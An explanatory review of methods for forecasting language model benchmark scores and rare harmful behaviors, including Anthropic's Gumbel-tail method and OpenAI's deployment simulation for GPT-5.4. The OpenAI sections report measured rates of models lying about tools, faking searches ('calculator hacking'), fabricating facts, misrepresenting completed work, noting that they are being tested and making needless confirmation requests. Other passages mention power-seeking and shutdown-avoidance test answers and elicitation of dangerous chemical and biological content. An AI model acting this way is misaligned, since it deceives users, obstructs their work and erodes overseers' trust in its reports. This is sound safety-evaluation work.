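Two years later, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a similar pattern in newer models and harder benchmarks. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible combinations. Two underlying numbers explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models had in common. This supports the assumption behind the earlier formulas but doesn't test the registered predictions. Their program, BenchPress, uses the pattern to estimate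 the missing scores.

For a test closer to real forecasting, they took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 and predicted each one using only models that had come out before it. They gave BenchPress 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the others. The table gives the median error in points for a typical model and for four of the 27:

| Known scores | Typical model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) | GPT-5 (67) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (65) | Grok 3 Beta (21) |
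|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement from five known scores to ten arises because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so with ten known, its median error could be no larger than the smallest of its 11 real errors. For a model with 34 scores, the median number for the 27 models, the median error falls between the 7th and 8th smallest of 24 real errors instead of between the 12th and 13th. The three models with the most scores are less affected, and their errors with ten known scores were still 4 to 6 points.

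An error of about 5 points is small enough to decide whether an expensive test is worth running, but it may be too large to show that a model is below a danger threshold. BenchPress also relies on the new model resembling earlier ones, so it may be less accurate for unusual models, where a developer would most need a warning. With five known scores, its error for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with few similar predecessors, was 7.2 points, among the largest of the 27.

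In a separate test on randomly hidden scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was given the scores of five similar models. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. BenchPress, which doesn't use names, had an error of 4.6. With the names, GPT-5.5 may have recalled published results, so its advantage can't count as forecasting skill.

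### Intervals and how often they held

Forecasters who give only a point estimate get a worse CRPS than they could. If their errors follow a bell curve, stating the full curve would lower their expected score by 29%. But *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier forecasts of benchmark scores as "point predictions lacking any quantification of uncertainty".

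That paper gives 95% intervals for models' scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the actual score. A calibrated forecaster should miss one time in twenty, so this is a good result unless the intervals were too wide, and most were narrow. The exceptions were GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning puzzles), where scores don't rise consistently with model size. The width came mainly from real differences between models, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much.

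A common shortcut for estimating uncertainty is to refit the curve to random samples of the training runs and report the spread of the predictions. The resulting intervals are too narrow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that they include uncertainty about the curve but omit the scatter of individual runs around it. If the curve is uncertain by 1 point and runs typically land 3 points away from it, the total uncertainty is about 3.2 points, but the shortcut gives 1. Adding more runs shrinks that estimate toward zero without reducing the scatter.

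*Practical Scaling Laws* recommends conformal prediction, which builds the interval from past forecasting errors. An 80% interval extends on either side of the new forecast by the size of error that 80% of earlier forecasts stayed within. The earlier errors have to come from comparable extrapolations, because errors on small models are a poor guide to the error in a forecast for a much larger one.

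Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a version of this method that widens the interval for scores that look harder to predict. They tested it on benchmarks with at least 30 results, hiding ten scores on each and varying how many of the others BenchPress could see:

| Visible scores on the benchmark | Median error | 80% intervals containing the score | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 79.9% | 32.3 points |
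| 10 | 5.0 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The intervals are almost perfectly calibrated but not very sharp. With five visible scores, a forecast of 60% would typically have an 80% interval of 44% to 76%. The median error of 5.8 points makes the method seem more precise than this because it doesn't reflect the larger errors that the interval has to cover.

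Conformal intervals are also calibrated almost by design, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The hidden scores in this test were randomly selected from models and benchmarks of the same period. A newly released model may differ from all of them, and the intervals for its scores could miss more than one time in five.

### Which predictions get published

AI companies have good reason to publish their correct predictions and can leave the failures unpublished. Suppose developers make 100 predictions and half succeed. If they publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers will see 45 successes and 15 failures, an apparent success rate of 75%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual publication rates, so we can't correct for this bias.

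Selection also happens within a publication. OpenAI charted one of its six groups of HumanEval problems. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that five benchmarks recover a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points, but they chose the five that worked best on the same scores they used to measure that error. They warn readers not to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

Testing a formula on models left out of the fit prevents the most obvious cheating, but a researcher who already has those models' results can still try several formulas, or several ways of dividing the models, and keep whichever predicts best. This freedom doesn't always make results look better. Ruan and colleagues changed how they divided the models for arithmetic tasks because the original division made prediction too easy.

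Registering a forecast in advance removes this freedom, but outsiders can check for omitted forecasts only if they can see the register before the results. OpenAI disclosed its HumanEval predictions only when it announced the results, so readers had to trust that it had not left out other registered predictions. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas before the new models existed, so anyone could have noticed if the promised check never appeared. In its 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. If developers published those predictions before training, outsiders could count the failures too.

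## Anthropic's method for forecasting rare behaviors

A benchmark score averages over many questions, but when a single response could do serious harm, a developer also needs to know about the worst cases. A test may never reach them, because developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users may later send it billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposes a way to use the smaller test to forecast the risk at the larger scale.

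Even a large test can miss rare behaviors that will occur in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model where one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get it to comply with a forbidden request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

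### Elicitation probabilities

A language model's responses are partly random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the behavior in question. If a model complies with a harmful query once in 100 tries, the elicitation probability is 1%, but a test that samples one response will usually record a refusal and won't show how close the model came to failing.

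Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response if the model answers each query once:

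aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Tiny probabilities can add up to a large aggregate risk. Suppose users send a million queries of these kinds:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of each | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 |
| 9,990 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.10 |

The worst-query risk is 1%, and only one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.5%. But the expected number of harmful responses is 0.3, which makes the aggregate risk about 26%. The queries that look safest contribute as much to the aggregate risk as the ten riskiest. A test of 1,000 queries drawn at random from this million, with one response to each, would have about a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful response and a 1% chance of including any of the ten riskiest queries.

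### The Gumbel-tail method

To forecast how high the elicitation probabilities will go, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of curves. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the highest of k scores is no more than x is

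exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location of the curve and β its spread. Now let S(x) be the share of all queries that score above x. The highest of k scores is no more than x only if all k of them are, which has probability (1 − S(x))^k, or about exp(−kS(x)) when S(x) is small. If the highest score follows the Gumbel curve, the two expressions must be equal, so

kS(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/β)
ln S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − ln k

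Among the highest scores, then, ln S(x) is a straight line, which we can write as ax + b with a negative. One query in n exceeds the score at which S(x) = 1/n. Solving for that score gives the forecast for a deployment of n queries:

x = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The top score among 1,000 queries stands for roughly one query in 1,000, and the tenth for one in 100. Suppose those two scores are −2.0 and −2.5 and the line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5 to the score:

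| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The forecast is sensitive to those ten scores. If the line reached −1.9 instead of −2.0 at one query in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 13%, and if it reached −2.1, it would be 2.5%.

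The method's most important assumption is that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small beta test can supply representative queries, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. The method also assumes that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern rather than one of the other two, and that the ten highest in the test already lie on the straight part of the curve. They argue for the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the scaling laws for training, since trying more queries to find the worst one is a little like training for longer.

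### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 kinds of dangerous chemical and biological information. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each kind, and the researchers divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. In most experiments, the behavior was producing one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because the probability of a known sentence can be found in a single calculation.

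Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 (47) | 2.37 (235) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.80 (6) | 3.66 (4,500) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.29 (19) | 2.52 (330) |

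For worst-query risk, the method's log error is 1.7 and the baseline's is 2.4, which gives the method a skill of about 30%. A log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. If the forecast for the riskiest query is 1 in 100,000, an error of that size in either direction would put the true value at 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 5 million. That may be accurate enough to decide which of several behaviors to investigate first, but it's too rough to show that a risk is below a limit unless the forecast is far below it.

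The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.67 powers of ten, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2,500. The method gives a single value without a range, so developers can't tell in advance whether a forecast is close or far off.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, instead of 72%. The 86% covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, while the 72% covers all the combinations of sizes, including tests with only 100 queries. Larger tests did improve the forecasts. The average log error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. But 100,000 queries are enough for only one deployment of 90,000,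 so the 86% comes from a single split for each kind of information.

The summary also gives the more favorable figure for another use of the method, deciding which of two models to use to search for harmful queries. It reports that the forecasts identified the better model 79% of the time when the choice was important. Across all cases, they did so 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner.

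In a smaller experiment that came closer to the real question, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword that indicated useful dangerous information. The method's log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. A sensible no-change baseline, which assumes that the highest probability in the test will remain the highest, had a log error of 0.47, a factor of 3, so the method has a skill of 64% against it. However, the deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and many of the probabilities were already large, so the forecasts had less room to be too low. A forecast of 30%, for example, can be too low by at most a factor of about three.

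The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the model had at most a 50% chance of choosing the misaligned answer on every test query, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions, the baseline had the smaller error in probability, 0.06 against 0.07, though not on the logarithmic scale.

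All of these deployments were simulated, whereas OpenAI later checked forecasts of misbehavior against real ChatGPT traffic. The simulated deployments were also far smaller than the billions of queries that motivate the method. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, and the worst-query forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered at most three, although they argue that reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

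### Why the line can be too high or too low

The Gumbel-tail forecasts underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates were also larger. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased. But a forecaster who knew exactly what score one query in n exceeds, and used it as the forecast, would underestimate the highest score among n queries about 63% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n is about 0.63. The Gumbel-tail rate of 34% is well below that, so the fitted line was usually too high.

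Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the top score in a test of 1,000 queries is, on average on a logarithmic scale, rarer than one in 1,000. The method therefore treats very high scores as more common than they are, which makes the line rise too fast. The bias is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor, and assigning ranks differently would remove it.

Other errors depend on the model. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare and risky kind of query that the test missed, the forecast will be too low, possibly far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case chosen for its large error. They had split the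 prompts at random between test and deployment, so the method can fail badly even when its main assumption holds.

Their solution is to train the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In a toy password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The typical reduction was only a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible.

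### Estimating rare outputs directly

The probability that a model writes one specific sentence understates the risk, because the model can give the same information in many other words. Measuring the chance of any harmful answer requires sampling many responses to each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer is given a weight of 1/1,000.

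On harmful requests to five open models, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the requests. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimates.

The same experiments show that testing one response per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of 313 requests harmfully. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocently rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Users who ask for the same things in slightly different words could therefore produce very different risks, which makes it harder to assume that test and deployment queries are alike.

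Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst-query risk for new queries. If a share F(τ) of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and the predictions for the other 70% were reliable. This was an easy test because each request had 25 versions, and a random split puts versions of the same request on both sides.

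Angell's method estimates how often the model's random choices lead to harm for a given query. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) removed the randomness from the model's choices and estimated how often a random input would produce a particular word or word fragment. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

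Importance sampling, this time over inputs, was the most accurate method. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating it was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second method because some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Their models had at most four layers and their inputs were strings of independently chosen fragments, so the results may not carry over to real conversations with large models.

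A newer method works on models that outsiders can only query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into steps that are each more common. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1%. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long responses. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts that a program assembles from word fragments, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see the behavior.

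### When underestimates cost more

An underestimate of a dangerous behavior may lead a developer to release a model that does serious harm, while an overestimate may lead it to delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards. Penalizing underestimates more heavily therefore seems natural, but a carelessly designed penalty rewards people for misstating their beliefs.

Suppose a grader multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p then expects a penalty of

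10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at p = 10q/(1 + 9q). Someone who believes 1% does best by stating 9%. The inflated figure may be a reasonable basis for a cautious decision, but it isn't a probability, and a record of such forecasts would be badly calibrated. The developer can get the same caution from an honest 1% by setting a lower threshold for action.

A proper score can still treat errors in the two directions differently. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

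q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

If the forecaster is unsure of q, the expected loss depends on p only through (average of q)/p + ln p. This has its minimum where p equals the average of q, so the loss is proper. The table compares the expected cost of being wrong by a factor of ten about a rare event:

| Score | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.81q² | 81q² |
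| Log | 1.4q | 6.7q |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 |

For rare events, the Brier score penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate. The log score gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero probability happens, but it still penalizes the overestimate almost five times as much, because rare events usually don't happen and the lower forecast then scores better. The Itakura–Saito loss is proper, like the other two, but it penalizes the underestimate almost five times as much as the overestimate.

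*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a family of proper scores with an adjustable setting for how much more heavily they penalize underestimates than overestimates. Unlike the Itakura–Saito loss, these scores stay finite when an estimate is exactly zero. On Wu and Hilton's test, the paper's new method beat or tied the older extrapolation method when errors in both directions were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method won because it tended to overestimate.

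The log errors that Jones and colleagues report weight overestimates and underestimates equally, and they are not proper scores for a probability. A forecaster minimizes expected absolute log error by stating the median of the values they consider possible, and expected squared log error by stating the geometric mean. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should give the event a probability of about 1 in 200, but would minimize their expected squared log error by stating 1 in 1,000, which in a safety claim would understate the risk about fivefold.

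## OpenAI's predictions of misbehavior rates in ChatGPT

OpenAI has forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT and then counted how often it did with real users, whereas Anthropic checked its forecasts of rare behaviors against simulated deployments. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, and similar retrospective forecasts for earlier models in the GPT-5 series.

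### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying details. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet listed. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades each reply against a fixed description of each known kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same model grades a sample of the new model's real replies, and the share it flags is compared with the forecast.

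Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes them comparable, but the grader's mistakes affect both. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will look as accurate as it would if the grader had caught them all.

To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, the researchers replayed conversations from a sample of about 200,000 that users had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They later graded about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats, outside developers' traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what people do with the model.

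The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of content OpenAI disallows, such as harassment and help with violent crime. Eight are kinds of misaligned behavior, mostly forms of deception. In "fabricated facts", for example, the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. In "calculator hacking", it uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The last category covers cases where the model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested.

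### What the forecasts had to beat

One baseline predicted that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other used OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. These tests measure failure rates on hard cases, so the researchers had to convert the results into predictions of the real rate. For each category, they used data from only three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithm of the test result to the logarithm of the real rate, then used that line to predict GPT-5.4's rate.

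Williams and colleagues filed three predictions in a public registry on March 6, 2026: that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than assuming no change, that it would also do better than the older tests, and that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies. They say they filed before the release, but the measurement period was to begin seven days after release and began on March 12, which implies a release on March 5. A time zone difference could explain the discrepancy. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes on April 21.

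The main results use the April forecasts, which were made without knowledge of the outcomes but more than six weeks after the release. This blinding rules out tuning the forecasts to the outcomes, though outsiders have to trust the team's account of who had seen what. Because the forecasts were made after the release, they don't show what OpenAI could have predicted on release day.

### Direction and correlation

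The main result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a content category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The older tests were right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Across all tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four are blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation was correct on all four of those, and the older tests were correct on two. Three of the older tests' six failures were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test made no prediction. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the older tests were correct on 9 and the simulation on 8. Across all nine categories for GPT-5.4, each method was correct on seven.

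The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three models. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common kinds from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

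### The comparison with no change

To score the rates themselves, the researchers used the binomial log-likelihood, which is the log score added up over every reply. If K of N replies show a behavior and the forecast rate was p, then

log penalty = −K ln p − (N − K) ln(1 − p)

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the simulation's penalty minus the penalty for predicting no change, in units called nats and scaled to 700,000 replies, so a negative number means the simulation did better.

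| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate (no change) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's rate | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −682 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −72 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −42 |
| Mentioning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −33 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −13 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | −11 |
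| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −10 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | −5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | −3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | −1 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | +1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | +2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | +6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +24 |
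| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | +45 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +53 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +97 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +399 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +697 |
| Total | | | | +452 |

The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but a higher penalty overall, so the evidence does not support the prediction that it would do better. It also tended to underestimate misbehavior in the eleven content categories, which is the more dangerous error. Eight of its forecasts there were too low, and its forecasts summed to 29% less than the actual rates.

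Williams and colleagues explain that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and that the simulation has a fixed bias that hurts its accuracy most when rates change little. They point out that the simulation came closer to the actual rate than a no-change forecast did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the size of the change is the no-change forecast's error, so picking the categories that changed most means picking those where that forecast did worst. A developer can't identify those categories before release.

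A fixed bias should largely cancel if the simulation is used to predict the change in a rate instead of the rate itself. The researchers also replayed the old conversations with GPT-5.2, which gives a simulated ratio between the two models' rates. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by this ratio gives another forecast for the nine categories that the older tests cover. Its penalty exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about 70 nats, against 120 for the simulation and 140 for a forecast of no change. Nobody registered this rule in advance, so it needs a test on another model.

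The simulation beat the older tests by 384 nats over those nine categories, but a forecast of no change would have beaten them by about 365. Nearly all of the simulation's lead over the older tests came from three categories. In two of these, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had passed every test prompt, so the fitted lines predicted rates far below the real ones.

### Corrections after the outcomes

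After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its registered baselines, both of which had made the baselines look worse than they were. The calculation for the older tests contained an error, and GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the average difference per category, again in nats over 700,000 replies, and Williams and colleagues' counts of categories won. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as favorable to the simulation if each category had been equally likely to favor either side.

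| Forecasts | Against no change | Against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | +34, won 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | −41, won 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20 | −55, won 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | −64, won 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| April 20, after corrections | +23, won 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | −43, won 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The copying error alone accounts for nearly all of the change from −55 to +23. It made the no-change forecast for fabricated facts more than four times too low, when the forecast would otherwise have been 17% too low.

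The team published corrections that weakened its own case, which counts in its favor. But the result against the older tests went from strong to borderline, and Williams and colleagues write that it should not be called confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05. The p-value was also calculated as if the nine categories were independent, though all come from one model and one simulation. The March forecasts, the only ones registered around the time of release, did not convincingly beat either baseline.

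OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gave simulated rates for the eleven content categories. The real rates were higher in ten of them, and totaled 312 per 100,000 replies against a simulated total of 181. The card correctly showed whether the rate rose or fell from GPT-5.2 in only four categories. It doesn't identify these estimates as the registered March forecasts. Its figures for GPT-5.2 also differ somewhat from the later ones, so the samples or the grading may have differed.

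OpenAI concluded from the estimates that very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior were unlikely. Extremist content then became about five times as common, though it remained very rare, and lying about tools and calculator hacking each became about three times as common. The improved simulation from April did predict the increase in lying about tools.

### One miss under three scoring rules

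The simulation predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In 700,000 replies, that means about 246 cases instead of 12. The simulation also predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled.

How bad this miss looks depends on the scoring rule. Both the Brier score and the log score are proper, but they measure the distance between two small probabilities very differently. Write θ for the observed rate. Compared with a forecaster who had said θ, the extra penalties over N replies are

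extra Brier penalty = N(p − θ)²
extra log penalty ≈ N(θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p)

The Brier penalty for forecasting the wrong rate is the square of the difference between the forecast and actual rates, which is tiny when both are low. For calculator hacking, the penalty totals 700,000 × 0.000335², or about 0.08. A forecast of the exact rate would still have had a total Brier score of about 246, because each case of calculator hacking adds almost 1. The forecast's error raised that total by only 0.03%.

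The log penalty depends mainly on the ratio of the true rate to the forecast rate. Each of the 246 cases in which the behavior occurred added ln 21, or about 3 nats, more to the penalty than it would have under a forecast of the true rate, for a total of about 747 nats. The low forecast reduced the penalty by about 235 nats on the replies in which the behavior did not occur, so the net extra penalty is about 512 nats, on top of the 2,206 that a forecast of the true rate would have received.

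The researchers' everyday measure is the multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. The three measures put the simulation's largest misses in three different orders:

| Behavior | Forecast | Outcome | Multiplicative error | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 0.08 | 512 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 2.66 | 732 |
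| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 97 |

The Brier score penalizes a 37% overestimate of a common behavior more than seven times as heavily as a 21-fold underestimate of a rarer one, calculator hacking. Calculator hacking accounts for 2% of the simulation's extra penalty over all 20 categories under the Brier score and 31% under the log score. A forecast that calculator hacking would never happen would have had an extra Brier penalty of 0.09, hardly more than the actual forecast's 0.08, but an infinite log penalty.

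There is a case for judging errors by their absolute size, as the Brier score does. The error on fabricated facts was 1,951 unexpected cases in a million replies, and the error on calculator hacking was 335. If every case does the same harm, the first error matters more. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large multiplicative errors, which change how common people expect a harm to be. That seems right for a rare and serious harm, since a developer who expects 12 cases and gets 246 has prepared for a much rarer problem. But the multiplicative error ignores how much evidence lies behind each rate. Two cases instead of one would count as a twofold error, the same as 2,000 instead of 1,000, even though the extra case could easily be chance.

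The baseline, which predicts no change, beats the simulation by 452 nats overall, but the result depends too much on single categories to settle which method is better. Leaving out calculator hacking cuts the baseline's lead to 53 nats, and leaving out fabricated facts instead puts the simulation ahead by 245. The simulation would trail by more than 1,100 without its one great success, lying about tools.

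Which forecast scores better also depends on the scoring rule. The no-change forecast also does better on the Brier score, with a total extra penalty of 1.8 versus 3.5 for the simulation. The simulation does slightly better on typical (geometric mean) multiplicative error, at about 1.75 versus 1.80 for no change.

### Accurate rates without ranges

Williams and colleagues use "rate calibration" to mean how close a forecast rate was to the actual rate. This is not calibration in the usual sense, because the registered forecasts were single numbers without probabilities or ranges. The results therefore don't show whether the team knew how uncertain its forecasts were.

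OpenAI's research announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 and tail errors roughly ten times as large. A reader could build a rough range from those figures, but only after the fact.

Forecast ranges that allowed only for sampling error in the two samples would have been far too narrow. If the simulation produced about 200,000 replies, 95% ranges of this kind would have contained 11 of the 20 outcomes. On the same assumption, the forecast for calculator hacking rested on about three cases, and chance alone was very unlikely to produce so few if the true rate was above 5 per 100,000. Most of the uncertainty was about whether the simulation resembled real use, and a bigger sample would not have reduced it.

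### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people's conversations change once the new model is released. The researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between the misbehavior rates in those replays and the real rates must come from the setting. The gap between those replay rates and the rates from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations.

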